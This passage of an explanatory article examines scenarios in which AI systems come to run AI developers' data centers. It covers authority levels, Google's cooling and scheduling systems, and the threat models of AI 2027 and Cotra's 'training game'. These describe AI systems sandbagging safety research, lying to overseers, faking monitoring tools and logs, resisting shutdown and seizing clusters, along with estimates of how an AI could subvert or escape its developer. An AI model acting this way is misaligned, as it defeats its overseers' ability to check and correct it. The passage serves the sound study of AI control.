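# Scenarios in which AI systems come to run AI developers' data centers

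## What it means for an AI to run a data center

An AI data center is a building, or a group of buildings, full of computers that a developer uses to train and run AI models. A cluster is a large group of these computers linked to share work, and it may fill part of one data center or span several. Running a data center involves keeping the machines powered and cool, deciding which job goes where, and controlling who gets in. Software has long done part of this work under human direction.

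Several published scenarios describe AI systems doing nearly all the work of running the data centers they run on. In *AI 2027*, published in 2025, a developer whose AI systems already do most of its research hands operations over to them. In other scenarios, an AI takes control without permission. "Running the data center" could mean anything from choosing the speed of a pump to deciding which humans may log in, so to judge the scenarios, we first need to know what the work consists of and how much of it the AI can do without a human.

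### The layers of work

The lowest layer of a data center is the physical plant, which consists of power, cooling and hardware. Servers turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, which a cooling plant has to remove. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes how such a plant works in a large building. Chilled water picks up heat from the indoor air, pumps return the warmed water to the plant, and cooling towers release the heat outdoors. When the weather is too warm for the towers to cool the water enough, refrigeration machines called chillers provide the remaining cooling. A rule-based program turns the equipment on and off and chooses its setpoints, which are target values such as a water temperature.

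The layer above the plant is cluster operations, which includes allocating computing jobs, changing configurations, installing software and repairing faults. Google Research, in *Solving virtual machine puzzles*, treats allocation as a packing problem made harder by not knowing at the start how long each job will last. A badly placed job can leave a server with spare capacity that is too small or unbalanced for other jobs to use, which engineers call stranding. Bad placement can also use up the empty machines that operators need for system updates and very large jobs.

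Security operations consist of deciding who may access which systems, watching for intrusions and responding to them. The work requires privileged access, which is permission to change a system's settings, its records or other users' permissions. NIST, the US standards agency, maintains a catalogue of safeguards for this work, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020). Its list of security functions includes creating accounts, setting permissions, choosing which events a system records and tuning its intrusion detection.

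Custody of the model weights is a separate layer. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever has them and enough computers can run it. RAND, a US research organization, warned in a report on securing weights that a thief would have direct access to the "crown jewels" of a developer's work. The report describes 38 distinct kinds of attack and five security levels for developers to aim at, according to *Securing AI Model Weights* by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most leading developers were just finishing the second level and moving into the third, where the threats include organized cybercriminals and insiders. An AI that operates a cluster would also be an insider, with permissions that its developer gave it.

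A developer cannot simply lock model weights away, because they need to be online to be useful for almost anything. OpenAI explains in *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* that customers' requests have to reach the machines that hold the weights, and that researchers need the weights on research clusters to train new models. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure*, the company protects unreleased weights by, among other things, requiring several people to approve each grant of access and restricting the traffic that may leave the network.

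Finally, someone decides which research gets computing time. OpenAI once promised a team working on controlling superintelligent AI 20% of the computing power it had secured up to then, spread over four years. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that the team never got it, and received far less through the regular budget, which the company reassessed every quarter. If they are right, the quarterly budget determined how much computing power the team got, despite the public promise. An AI that drew up such budgets would set the research agenda, including how much effort goes into checking AI systems like itself.

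Control of one layer can give access to another. An operator who can install any software on a machine can often access whatever the machine stores, including model weights, unless someone has built a barrier between the software and the data.

### Four levels of authority

For any of these tasks, an AI can hold one of four levels of authority:

- Advice: the AI recommends something, and a human decides and carries it out.
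- Prior approval: the AI prepares an action and carries it out once a human has agreed.
- Later review: the AI acts at once, and humans check afterwards.
- Unchecked access: the AI acts with privileged access, and no human routinely checks what it does.

The level applies to each task separately, so one system can place jobs on its own but only advise on permissions. In *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI*, OpenAI describes an early case of AI advising on security operations. An employee searches an internal tool for a resource they need, and GPT-4, a model the company released in 2023, suggests a role that would grant access to it. Humans check the request, and some roles require approval from several people. The suggestions are meant to steer employees away from overly broad roles, so in this case the company used AI to tighten access.

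Prior approval and later review both depend on careful people and accurate records. Someone who approves four hundred requests a day can barely consider each one, and someone who reviews last week's actions has to trust the log.

### Formal and effective control

Formal control is the recognized right to decide what a system does, while effective control is the practical ability to make that decision and enforce it. In ordinary companies, one person can have formal control while another has effective control. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models how this happens between a boss and a subordinate.

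In the model, the subordinate studies the possible projects and learns what each is worth with probability *e*. The boss also studies them and learns the same with probability *E*. If she learns what they are worth, she picks her own favorite; otherwise she does best to accept the subordinate's proposal, because a blind choice could easily be worse. So with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*, she approves the subordinate's proposal without knowing what the projects are worth, although she keeps the formal right to overrule it. Suppose a manager can properly examine one proposal in twenty (*E* = 0.05), and the AI making the proposals learns what the options are worth nine times in ten (*e* = 0.9). Then the manager rubber-stamps the AI's choice in 0.95 × 0.9, or about 86%, of cases.

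Aghion and Tirole do not treat this as negligence. The boss's expected gain, before she subtracts the cost of her own effort, is

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*

where *B* is the profit from her favorite project and *α*, a number above 0 and at most 1, is the fraction of it that she can expect from the subordinate's favorite. As long as *α* is above zero, accepting an informed proposal beats doing nothing. They show that bosses lose more of their real say when they have too many matters in hand, when decisions are urgent, and when several superiors must agree before any of them can step in. A cluster on which AI agents make changes faster than people can read them would have at least the first two problems.

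The model applies only partly to AI systems. If an AI is misaligned, meaning its aims conflict with those its developer intended, *α* could be negative, in which case rubber-stamping is a mistake. More important for data centers, the boss in the model can always get her way by learning more, but an operator with privileged access might keep her from learning, or leave her knowing exactly what is wrong and unable to change it. Effective control therefore has to include the ability to enforce decisions.

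Control can pass to an AI by delegation, seizure or drift. In delegation, the developer knowingly gives an AI authority over operations, perhaps to save time or money. (Aghion and Tirole use the word only for giving away the formal right itself.) The developer will usually keep the right to take the authority back, but may no longer be able to do so. In a seizure, an AI, or a small group of people using one, gains control without permission from anyone authorized to give it. In drift, control passes through many small decisions, without anyone deciding to transfer it. For example, one team stops reading a class of approval requests because they have always been fine, and another lets the agent restart machines at night, then later lets it change their settings.

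All of these can occur in one scenario. A developer might openly delegate cluster operations to an AI, let its permissions expand over a year, and then lose its remaining control in a seizure that the expanded permissions made possible.

### Cooling, scheduling and a hypothetical agent

In 2016, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended cooling settings for data centers, and operators vetted the recommendations and carried them out. By 2018, the AI was controlling the cooling directly, as Gamble and Gao reported in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (2018). The idea of direct control came from operators' complaints that following the recommendations took too much effort and supervision.

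Every five minutes the system reads thousands of sensors and predicts how different combinations of settings would affect energy use. It discards actions that would break safety constraints or in which it has low confidence, and sends the best remaining ones to the data center, where a local control system checks them against its own constraints before carrying them out. Operators can leave AI mode at any time, and the plant then returns to ordinary rules. Luo and colleagues later tried a similar method on two commercial buildings, where the AI could control only twelve settings and switches, and the local building system could alter any instruction before it reached the equipment.

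Gamble and Gao put the energy savings at about 30%, up from 12% at launch nine months earlier. According to *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026), critics faulted Google's claim of 40% savings from the earlier, advisory system because it lacked peer review and others could not reproduce it. Better-documented work at Google used a different method and cut cooling costs by 17.9%, and a later AI system cut energy use in a working data center by 14 to 21%.

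The limits on what the AI can access matter more for control than the savings do. The AI acts within limits that people set in advance, and people review its actions later. Setting water temperatures cannot create a user account, copy model weights or disable the operators' override. If every safeguard failed, the servers would overheat or shut down, which would be expensive and obvious to everybody.

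Job scheduling at Google involves an AI in quite another way. The announcement of the company's coding agent, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), explains the method: language models propose programs, automatic evaluators run and score them, and the most promising ones become the starting point for the next round. Google applied it to a rule inside Borg, the software that assigns jobs to machines across its data centers. Borg first works out which machines could take a job at all, and the rule only ranks those. The one that AlphaEvolve found fits on a line. Let *c* be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and *m* the share of its free memory. The machine's score is

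−(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*)

and, other things equal, the job goes to the machine with the highest score. The last two terms add up to least when *c* and *m* are equal, so the rule favors machines on which the job would use up processor and memory in step.

A job might need 4 processor cores and 16 gigabytes of memory. On a machine with 8 cores and 32 gigabytes free, *c* and *m* are both 0.5 and the score is −3. On a machine with 5 cores and 64 gigabytes free, *c* is 0.8, *m* is 0.25 and the score is about −4.6. The first machine scores higher, so it gets the job. The job would have left the second machine with one free core and 48 gigabytes of free memory, and few later jobs could have used that memory. By May 2025, Google had used the rule for over a year, and it was recovering an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide.

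Google schedules jobs using a short piece of code that an AI wrote. Engineers tested the code against records of real workloads before Google installed it, and they can read it and remove it, so the AI's role is advisory. A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the agent that wrote the code as a core component of the company's infrastructure and a regular tool in the design of its next AI chips. Reliance like this could lead to drift, particularly as the proposals get harder to follow. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, called one circuit design that went into the chips counterintuitive. But the infrastructure examples the company gives are all designs and rules, and none gives the AI standing permission to control the machines.

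Suppose an agent that runs a cluster's operations also has privileged access to the rules on who may do what on that cluster and to the logs of what everyone there, including the agent, has done.

Security practice already discourages giving one person this combination. NIST advises organizations not to let staff who administer access also administer audits, because privileged users who are being audited can block the audit or alter its records. Its rule on keeping privileges to a minimum also covers software acting on a user's behalf, so the reasoning does not depend on the operator being human. NIST's remedies include storing logs on a physically separate system, writing them to media that nobody can overwrite, and requiring two people to authorize any deletion.

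Either power alone would leave the developer with some check on the agent. If the agent could change access rules but not logs, a reviewer could see what it had done and, with help from someone whose access was intact, undo it. If it could change logs but not access rules, it could hide its actions but could still do only what its permissions allowed. With both powers, it could widen its own permissions, narrow those of the people who might stop it, and remove the evidence from the logs. The developer might sincerely describe the arrangement as later review, but the reviewers would see only what the agent had left in the logs. The true level would be unchecked access, even though no one had chosen it.

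Of the three systems, only this agent bears directly on loss of control. The cooling AI and AlphaEvolve work within limits that people control, but this agent could change those limits. This matters even if the agent has no bad aims, because a mistaken change to the access rules could lock engineers out just as firmly as a deliberate one. An agent with these powers might run a cluster impeccably for years, but the developer would be depending on the agent's good behavior after giving up the main way to check it. The cooling and scheduling systems matter indirectly, because their success at narrow tasks is an argument for giving AI wider ones.

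### Scenarios and forecasts

A scenario is an account of how events could unfold, with each step leading to the next. A probability forecast is an estimate of how likely an outcome is. Someone who writes a scenario has to pick a particular order of events, and often a particular kind of company and particular months, so sensible readers don't expect all of it to come true. They can fairly expect each step to have a believable cause. A forecaster may skip the steps but has to get the odds about right.

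Added detail tends to make a story easier to believe. It also makes the whole story less likely, since every further step is one more thing that has to happen. Take a story in five steps. AI systems come to do most of a developer's research; the developer gives them cluster operations; it then adds security operations; the AI in charge is misaligned; and nobody finds out in time to take control back. Suppose, purely for the arithmetic, that each step is 80% likely given that the earlier ones have happened. The probability of all five is

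0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.32768

or about 33%. A reader who nodded at every step might well have guessed something higher. Modest disagreements also compound: at 90% a step the whole story comes out at 59%, and at 70% it comes out at 17%.

The condition "given that the earlier ones have happened" is essential because a developer under enough pressure to hand over cluster operations is probably more willing than most to hand over security operations too. The third step may therefore be much more likely after the second than on its own. Multiplying the stand-alone probabilities would make the scenario look less likely than it is.

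The 33% is the probability that an AI gains control by one route, and treating it as the total probability of AI control would be the opposite mistake. An AI could also gain control through drift, or by seizing it without a prior hand-over. If those routes had probabilities of 10% and 5%, and at most one of the three could happen, the total would be 48%. If more than one could happen, the total would be somewhat lower, because simple addition would count the overlap twice. A critic who shows that one step in one story is impossible has therefore ruled out only that route.

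## AI 2027: operations handed over by an automated research lab

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenBrain, a fictional American company that becomes an automated research lab, meaning a developer in which AI systems do most of the research and engineering. In about two years, OpenBrain trains five main models, Agent-1 to Agent-5, and gives each more to do than the one before. By September 2027, Agent-4 runs the company's cybersecurity and is misaligned. When evidence of the misalignment comes out, a committee has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4. The story then splits into two endings, one in which AI kills almost everyone in 2030 and another in which a small group of people keeps control of the AI.

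### What the authors claimed for it

The scenario's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI. He wrote it with Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, the top-ranked competitive forecaster Eli Lifland and the blogger Scott Alexander. Alexander explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that he had joined as a part-time volunteer to make the text more engaging. The group drafted the story one period at a time, asking what would happen next, and started over many times. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

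AI 2027's stated goal was to predict accurately, but its claim about dates was weaker than its title suggests. According to a note added in November 2025, 2027 had been the authors' most likely single year for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any mental work a person can. Their medians had been somewhat later, meaning they thought it more likely than not that such AI would arrive after 2027. They also considered it plausible that the progress they placed in 2027, from AI that can mostly do an engineer's job to AI that beats humans at everything, would happen up to five times slower or faster than in the scenario.

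In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland acknowledged that adding detail makes a scenario less likely, and said he and his coauthors wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed. They mostly extended existing trends through the end of 2026. They were much less sure of their guesses for the period after that, when AI in the story speeds up its own development. They have since revised their dates, and in 2026 their nonprofit, the AI Futures Project, reported that coding agents had been improving faster than it expected. The group has also moved from prediction to advice, and now proposes delaying superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans at every mental task) until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

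The authors wrote the catastrophic "race" ending first because it seemed to them the most plausible continuation. They then wrote the "slowdown" ending by asking what would most likely leave humans in control from the same starting point. They recommend neither ending.

### From Agent-1 to Agent-5

OpenBrain concentrates on AI that can speed up AI research. AI 2027 measures the effect with a progress multiplier, which is how many times faster research advances with AI help than with human researchers alone. At a multiplier of 1.5, one week with AI yields as much progress as a week and a half without it.

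The table gives the main figures from *AI 2027*. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, supplies the multiplier for Agent-5.

| Model and date | Copies | Speed (human = 1) | Progress multiplier | Main tasks | Remaining human role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-1, late 2025 | Not given | Not given | 1.5 in early 2026, later 2 | Coding and help with research; later, watching network traffic | Splitting work into small pieces and managing it closely |
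| Agent-2, January 2027 | Thousands as researchers, and three data centers full making training data | Not given | 3 | Building and running experiments | Each researcher manages a team of AIs |
| Agent-3, March 2027 | 200,000, rising to 250,000 in June | 30 | 4 in March, 10 in June | All coding and most research; later, checking Agent-4 | Choosing research directions and giving broad feedback |
| Agent-4, September 2027 | 300,000 | 50 | 50 | Research, cybersecurity and much of the company's daily running | Trying to follow, and deciding which models to use |
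| Agent-5, November 2027 | 400,000 | 100 to 200 | 1,000 by December | Research, data centers, product design, lobbying and military work | Approving high-level decisions |

The extra labor buys less speed than one might expect. Agent-4's copies do as much thinking as 15 million people working around the clock (300,000 × 50), yet research goes only 50 times faster, because OpenBrain lacks the computing power to run all the experiments they could design. The multiplier also covers only improvements in algorithms, which the authors take to be about half of AI progress. The other half comes from adding computing power, and that continues at its normal pace. At a multiplier of 10, overall progress is therefore about

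0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5

times as fast as usual, which the authors give as about 5.

If ideas are plentiful and computing time is scarce, deciding which experiments run on the cluster becomes one of the most powerful jobs in the company. In June 2027, OpenBrain uses 6% of its computing power to run copies of Agent-3 and 25% for experiments.

AI 2027 dates its later models by estimating how long human researchers alone would need to get from one milestone to the next, then shortening that time according to how much AI would speed up the work. The resulting dates are March 2027 for an AI better than the best human coder, August for one better than the best human at all AI research tasks, and December for superintelligence.

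In June, the lab's research would slow by half if all the humans left. By September, they can barely follow it, and "AI 2027" compares their relationship with the AIs to that of a board of directors with its company. They still have the formal right to decide, but in terms of Aghion and Tirole's model, the probability that they know enough to use that right is falling toward zero.

Security measures against human spies make leaks less likely, but they also remove people who might have noticed something wrong with the AI. Dean expects the number of employees with access to the most sensitive research to fall from 2,000 in December 2026 to 100 a year later, which leaves one such person for every 4,000 copies of Agent-5. In May 2027, the company also sidelines or fires people sympathetic to AI safety, for fear that they might talk to outsiders.

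### What the AI gets to run

OpenBrain hands over operations in stages. Over about 18 months, AI takes on roles in cluster operations, security operations, monitoring and the design of new models. "AI 2027" doesn't use the four levels of authority, so some of the classifications below are judgment calls.

| Date | What the story states | Level of authority | What readers have to infer |
|---|---|---|---|
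| January to March 2027 | Agent-2 makes training data and helps invent the methods behind Agent-3 | Later review | That humans do not approve each step |
| February 2027 | An Agent-1 monitor notices an unusual data transfer and alerts the company's leaders | Advice | That it could not block the transfer itself |
| April 2027 | Agent-2 checks Agent-3's work and flags suspicious results | Advice | How often humans follow up |
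| June 2027 | Agent-3 writes, tests and submits code on its own; results of experiments go up the chain | Later review | That it also starts jobs on the cluster without asking |
| From June 2027 | Agent-3 suggests how to allocate resources | Advice | That these include computing power |
| By September 2027 | Agent-3 and Agent-4 grade Agent-4's behavior, and the grades shape its training | Later review | That nobody approves individual grades |
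| September 2027 | Agent-4 watches the network, attacks it to find weaknesses and repairs them | Later review | That it has privileged access |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 has significant control over the company's daily operation | Later review | That this includes cluster operations |
| October and November 2027, race ending | Agent-4 designs Agent-5, and the company debates whether to use it | Later review of the research; prior approval of internal deployment | How much of the design anyone understood |
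| November 2027, race ending | Agent-5 designs much of the system that monitors it | Later review at best | Who, if anyone, checked the design |
| November 2027, race ending | OpenBrain gives Agent-5 more autonomy in several areas, including improving data centers and power plants | Later review | Which permissions come with the autonomy |
| Mid-2028, race ending | Agent-5 controls all of OpenBrain's computing power, and the monitoring no longer works | Unchecked access, with prior approval for high-level decisions | Whether humans could still cut the power |

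"Internal deployment" in the table means use of a model within the company, often before or without public release. All the models in the table except Agent-1 do this work while they are still used only internally. OpenBrain releases a smaller version of Agent-3 in July 2027, but the public learns of Agent-4 only from a leak.

The September entry on cybersecurity matters most for what follows. AI 2027 calls Agent-4 "a natural choice" for cybersecurity because it hacks better than any human and China has already stolen Agent-2's weights, but the scenario never shows anyone making that choice. Agent-4's earlier rise therefore looks more like gradual drift than the November grant of autonomy, which is plainly delegation.

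AI 2027 also leaves unclear how much power the job gives Agent-4. Watching traffic and repairing weaknesses are parts of security operations, but the scenario does not specify who creates user accounts, sets permissions or keeps the logs. A reader may well assume that Agent-4 can change both permissions and logs, like the hypothetical agent in the previous section. Dean makes this more plausible by suggesting that AI may write most of the security code once it is far better than humans at such work, but the scenario does not confirm it. AI 2027 first clearly states that an AI controls the cluster in its account of mid-2028.

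Copies of Agent-3 monitor Agent-4 by checking every line of code it writes and reporting anything suspicious to humans. In a footnote, AI 2027 assumes that monitoring gets 1% of the company's computing power. It calculates that if the monitor needs a tenth as much computing power as Agent-4, it can check a tenth of Agent-4's computation. That is right only if Agent-4 uses nearly all of the company's computing power, in which case checking everything would take 10% of the total. If Agent-4 used 6%, as the copies of Agent-3 did in June, a full check would take 0.6%, well under the 1% assumed for monitoring.

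A bigger monitoring budget might not help much. Since Agent-3, OpenBrain's models have reasoned partly in long strings of numbers, which AI 2027 calls neuralese, instead of only in English. Agent-4's neuralese is as hard for Agent-3 to understand as Agent-3's is for humans, so the monitor could check every step and still not understand most of them.

### Why Agent-4 has no need to escape

OpenBrain writes a document called the Spec, which lists the goals and rules it wants its models to follow. But training mostly rewards success at difficult tasks, and it rewards honesty reliably only where someone can check the answer. In AI 2027, this gradually distorts what the models learned earlier about being helpful and honest. A model might come to treat a convenient falsehood as honest enough, or begin to pursue knowledge and resources for their own sake rather than to complete its tasks.

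AI 2027 describes Agent-2 as mostly aligned, Agent-3 as misaligned but not working against the company, and Agent-4 as working against it. Agent-4 wants to continue AI research and gain knowledge and influence, and it has almost no concern for what humans want. Individual copies do not mind being switched off, since this happens all the time in ordinary research, but the copies as a group try to preserve themselves. AI 2027 stresses that there is no agreement on what goals such systems would have, and that its authors chose one possibility to make the story concrete.

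Agent-4 stays on OpenBrain's computers because it has more to gain there than by copying itself elsewhere. As long as OpenBrain trusts it, the company will keep giving it responsibilities and will eventually ask it to design Agent-5. Agent-4 plans to make Agent-5 loyal to Agent-4. An escape would risk all of this, since somebody would probably notice eventually. Agent-4 probably could have tried to escape. In January, OpenBrain's safety team had already found that Agent-2, if it somehow got out, might be able to break into other servers, install copies of itself and avoid detection.

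Dean's estimates support the argument. He distinguishes three things that an AI might achieve against its developer's wishes:

- Partial subversion: it gains enough computing power to run unmonitored work, and humans either don't know or can't regain control without shutting the machines down completely.
- Full subversion: it controls a whole cluster, including the means of switching it off, so that humans would have to intervene physically.
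- Self-exfiltration: it copies itself to storage outside the places where its overseers meant it to stay.

He estimates that OpenBrain's best model has a 30%, 10% and 4% chance of success in August 2027, and an 80%, 50% and 30% chance by December. At both dates, he gives taking over the building a better chance than leaving it.

A rough comparison shows that Agent-4 has a strong case for staying. Suppose that a successful escape would give it everything it wants, and a failed one would give it nothing. It should then stay if its chance of shaping its successor undetected is above 4% on the August figure, or above 30% on the December figure. The real thresholds would be lower, because escaped copies would have to find computers to run on, while OpenBrain has a fifth of the world's computing power suitable for AI.

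Dean's percentages are rough estimates, and their order is more believable than their size. He started from a poll of ten participants in a security forecasting session, who gave their views on how skilled at hacking an AI would have to be to take over its servers or escape. He then lowered the results by hand to allow for the extreme security in the scenario.

Kokotajlo and colleagues give three reasons why an AI like Agent-4 might try to escape after all. It might find it too difficult to make a successor share its goals. Being caught might have few consequences, since a company in a race might only apply a hasty fix to the copies it still has. And escaped copies could act faster and more aggressively because they would no longer need human approval. The first reason seems the most serious, since humans in the story have failed at the same task. Kokotajlo and colleagues respond that Agent-4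 can assign hundreds of thousands of superhuman researchers to the problem, while the company has about ten alignment researchers with the necessary access and many Agent-3 copies whose judgment they can't trust.

The argument holds only while Agent-4 expects the company to keep trusting it. An AI that expects its developer to shut it down soon has much less to lose by escaping.

### The evidence and the vote

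Agent-4 deliberately does poor work on the small part of safety research that might expose it. Agent-3 finds signs of this by adding random noise to copies of Agent-4, a technique designed to detect models that underperform on purpose. The noisy copies do better on some safety tasks. Noise would normally make a model worse, so the improvement suggests that Agent-4 had been trying to fail and that the noise interfered.

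Other evidence comes from OpenBrain's probes, which read a model's internal activity for signs of particular subjects. They show Agent-4 thinking about deception and AI takeover while doing unrelated work. The safety team has also deliberately trained some models to be hostile, and found that its methods could not reliably detect or remove the hostility. Each finding has an innocent explanation. The probes give false alarms, and the experiment shows only that OpenBrain might not notice if Agent-4 were hostile.

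The safety researchers circulate a memo asking the company to stop using Agent-4 until they know more. They suggest that Agent-3 could design a more transparent replacement, even if it is less capable. In August, company and government officials had agreed on a system for shutting down data centers in an emergency if anyone detected anything suspicious there. In September the company has ample grounds for suspicion, but it holds a series of meetings. Its leaders fear losing their lead over DeepCent, a fictional Chinese rival that is two months behind.

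In October, a whistleblower gives the memo to the *New York Times*. After a public outcry, the White House expands its contract with OpenBrain to set up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government representatives. The researchers tell the committee that the whole project depends on an AI that may be misaligned. Their opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that China is close behind. The chief executive proposes to keep using Agent-4 with extra safety training and better monitoring.

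The committee votes 6–4 to continue in the race ending and 6–4 to slow down and reassess in the slowdown ending. Two people changing their votes would be enough to reverse the decision, but "AI 2027" doesn't estimate how likely either vote is.

### The race ending

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain first makes a few quick fixes. It changes the Spec and retrains Agent-4 a little, which removes the warning signs but not the misalignment. Agent-4 becomes more careful and continues its main task, designing Agent-5. It does much of its research on making Agent-5 loyal to Agent-4 openly, because this work looks very similar to research on making Agent-5 follow the Spec. When humans ask for explanations, Agent-4 gives needlessly confusing ones.

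After some debate, OpenBrain starts using Agent-5 in November and leaves its monitoring in place. By then the monitoring is nearly worthless, because Agent-5 designed much of it and Agent-4, one of the monitors, is on Agent-5's side. Most of the work goes to Agent-5 because it is cheaper and faster to run than Agent-3 or Agent-4, and managers find it hard to justify paying more for a less intelligent model. Agent-5 also supplies a tool for reading AI thoughts, which gives accurate results whenever anyone tests it but falsely reports that Agent-5's own thoughts are harmless.

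At this point Agent-5 has not taken over the data center by force. It could show humans fake code, but they might notice. They can still read all the real code but don't understand it, so the review meant to keep the AI in check continues without giving anyone effective control.

The committee, pleased by what Agent-5 might do for data centers, profits and the contest with China, then gives it more autonomy. China is badly frightened and offers large concessions in return for a pause, but the President turns them down. In December, humans could probably still shut Agent-5 down, but AI 2027 describes that month as probably the last in which they had a plausible chance of keeping control of their future. By the middle of 2028, Agent-5 has complete control of OpenBrain's computing power. It still asks permission for high-level decisions and almost always gets it.

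In the rest of the ending, Agent-5 persuades the US military to use it widely, and American and Chinese AIs direct a rapid expansion of robot factories. In 2029 the AIs negotiate a peace under which both countries replace them with a joint successor, Consensus-1. Consensus-1 secretly serves the goals of the misaligned AIs, and in 2030 it kills nearly all humans because they are in the way of its expansion.

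### The slowdown ending

In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, which follows the opposite vote, OpenBrain locks the memory that Agent-4's copies share before shutting Agent-4 down. Half a million copies then have to write to each other in English on Slack, where weaker models can read everything. The alignment team searches the messages for lies and uses them to train a lie detector.

OpenBrain also brings in several dozen outside researchers, which gives it five times as much expertise in aligning such systems. They take saved versions of Agent-4 from earlier weeks, isolate them and ask each the same questions about its research. All the copies claim that the work is too complicated for humans. When the researchers press for details, the copies contradict each other because they can't agree on a story. It turns out that Agent-4 had largely worked out how to interpret the inside of an AI model,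 and was hiding this so that it could use it on its successor. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and restarts older models.

The next model, Safer-1, reasons in English that humans can read. As a result, its progress multiplier is only 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4 by then. It is still misaligned, but the researchers would see any serious plotting in its written reasoning. By studying where its goals go wrong, they develop better training methods and produce Safer-2, which is aligned and also reasons in readable English.

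Several choices about access and monitoring separate this ending from the other one. The company cuts communication between copies of the suspect model, Agent-4, admits outside experts, and accepts a large loss of speed in return for reasoning it can read. It also stops Agent-4 from designing the next model as it chooses, although a footnote says researchers still use its help to train Safer-1 because research now moves too fast for humans alone. The committee later requires all its members to approve changes to the Spec. It also lets every member read the logs of the others' conversations with the most powerful models, so that none of them can secretly use AI to plot against the rest.

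The outcome also depends on more than good choices. By December the slowdown has cost OpenBrain its lead, but it can still compete because the President has in effect closed the five next-largest American projects and sold most of their computing power to OpenBrain, raising its share of the world total from 20% to 50%. The researchers are also lucky that humans can understand Agent-4's discoveries and that a model with readable reasoning can still do useful work.

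The shutdown goes remarkably smoothly. In October, Agent-4 is still the company's cybersecurity expert, and the story does not explain who takes over that job. Agent-4 has little reason left to stay in the data center, since OpenBrain no longer trusts it and might soon switch it off. Yet it mostly keeps to its assigned tasks, hoping its lies won't be discovered. By Dean's estimates, an AI at this stage would have a substantial chance of taking over at least some servers. *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* (2026), a later scenario by other writers, questions the assumption that OpenBrain could simply shut Agent-4 down.

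Even in this ending, humans do not regain control of the details. In April 2028, nearly half a million copies of Safer-4, a superintelligence designed by Safer-3, are doing AI research at 40 times human speed. The test results look good, but AIs wrote most of the tests, as well as the argument that the system is safe. The alignment team knows that it would discover any misalignment in Safer-4 too late. The committee keeps effective control because the earlier work on Safer-2 actually succeeded, but by this stage its members could not easily tell if that work had failed.

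In AI 2027, the same situation goes wrong in China. In June 2028, American diplomats warn their Chinese counterparts that China's AI, DeepCent-2, is probably misaligned, and offer a set of tests. The Chinese have older models run the tests in Chinese data centers, and DeepCent-2 passes. The American diplomats ask how long DeepCent-2 has effectively been in charge of security there, but get no useful answer. A month later, DeepCent-2 secretly offers to betray China.

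## Stories in which an AI takes control it was not given

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain hands over most of what Agent-4 and Agent-5 end up controlling. In three other works, an AI takes more control than it was given. Ajeya Cotra's 2022 argument begins with delegation and ends with an uprising. In a 2025 story by Joshua Clymer, an AI secretly takes over its developer's computers, and in a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, an AI steals a copy of itself and runs it elsewhere. The works differ on why an AI would want a data center, which affects how a developer could best protect itself.

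### Alex and the training game

Cotra (2022), in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, imagines a company, Magma, that trains a model named Alex to do everything a scientist can do at a computer. She argues that an AI takeover is more likely than not if three assumptions hold:

- Racing forward: companies keep training the most powerful models they can, and don't pause before those models could defeat humanity.
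- Scaling: today's basic training method, applied to larger models and harder tasks, is enough to produce AI that can do frontier research on its own.
- Naive safety effort: companies work hard on everyday safety, but take only the obvious precautions against a takeover.

Cotra considers the scaling assumption plausible. She adopts the other two to find out what would happen if nobody took special precautions.

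Magma first trains Alex to predict text and video, then to imitate what people do at a computer. After that it uses reinforcement learning, in which Alex attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned a high reward. Some rewards come from automatic measures, such as how fast a program runs, but many come from human graders. Alex learns a lot about those graders and about how its own training works because Magma wants it to be good at AI research.

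When a grader is wrong about something, Alex scores higher by agreeing than by correcting them. Cotra gives the example of the Catholic Church training Alex in the 1400s. If Alex worked out that the Earth goes around the Sun, it would score best by keeping quiet. Better graders and tougher tests would leave fewer such cases. But as long as a few remain, the highest-scoring strategy is to always look honest and deceive people when that raises Alex's score, and plain honesty could at best tie with it. Cotra calls this strategy "playing the training game".

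This does limited harm in the lab, where Alex has no direct internet access and engineers can easily shut it down. But Alex passes every safety test, so Magma connects hundreds of thousands of copies or more to the internet and sets them to work on chips, robots and AI. Up to this point, Alex has only the control that Magma gave it. The copies' discoveries pay for more copies, and before long the data center contains a "virtual civilization" more advanced than the human one. Cotra compares the researchers watching it to someone from 1700 trying to follow a sped-up film of the next three centuries. They can still reward Alex for crude results such as higher profits, but they can't judge its individual decisions.

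What Alex then seizes depends on the goals it has developed. If its goal is a high number in the reward record, it would take the Magma data center that holds the record by force, edit the number and keep humans out. If its goal is for people to believe it is doing well, it could control everything they see, for example by giving made-up, impressive records to anyone who asked for a cluster's logs. Cotra thinks Alex would probably still seize control if it cared about something other than reward, because humans who can retrain or delete it are an obstacle to most goals.

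Her argument about timing can be written as a comparison. Let *C* be the value to Alex of continuing to cooperate, *W* the value of a successful takeover, *L* the value of a failed one and *p* the chance of success. An attempt is worthwhile when

*pW* + (1 − *p*)*L* > *C*

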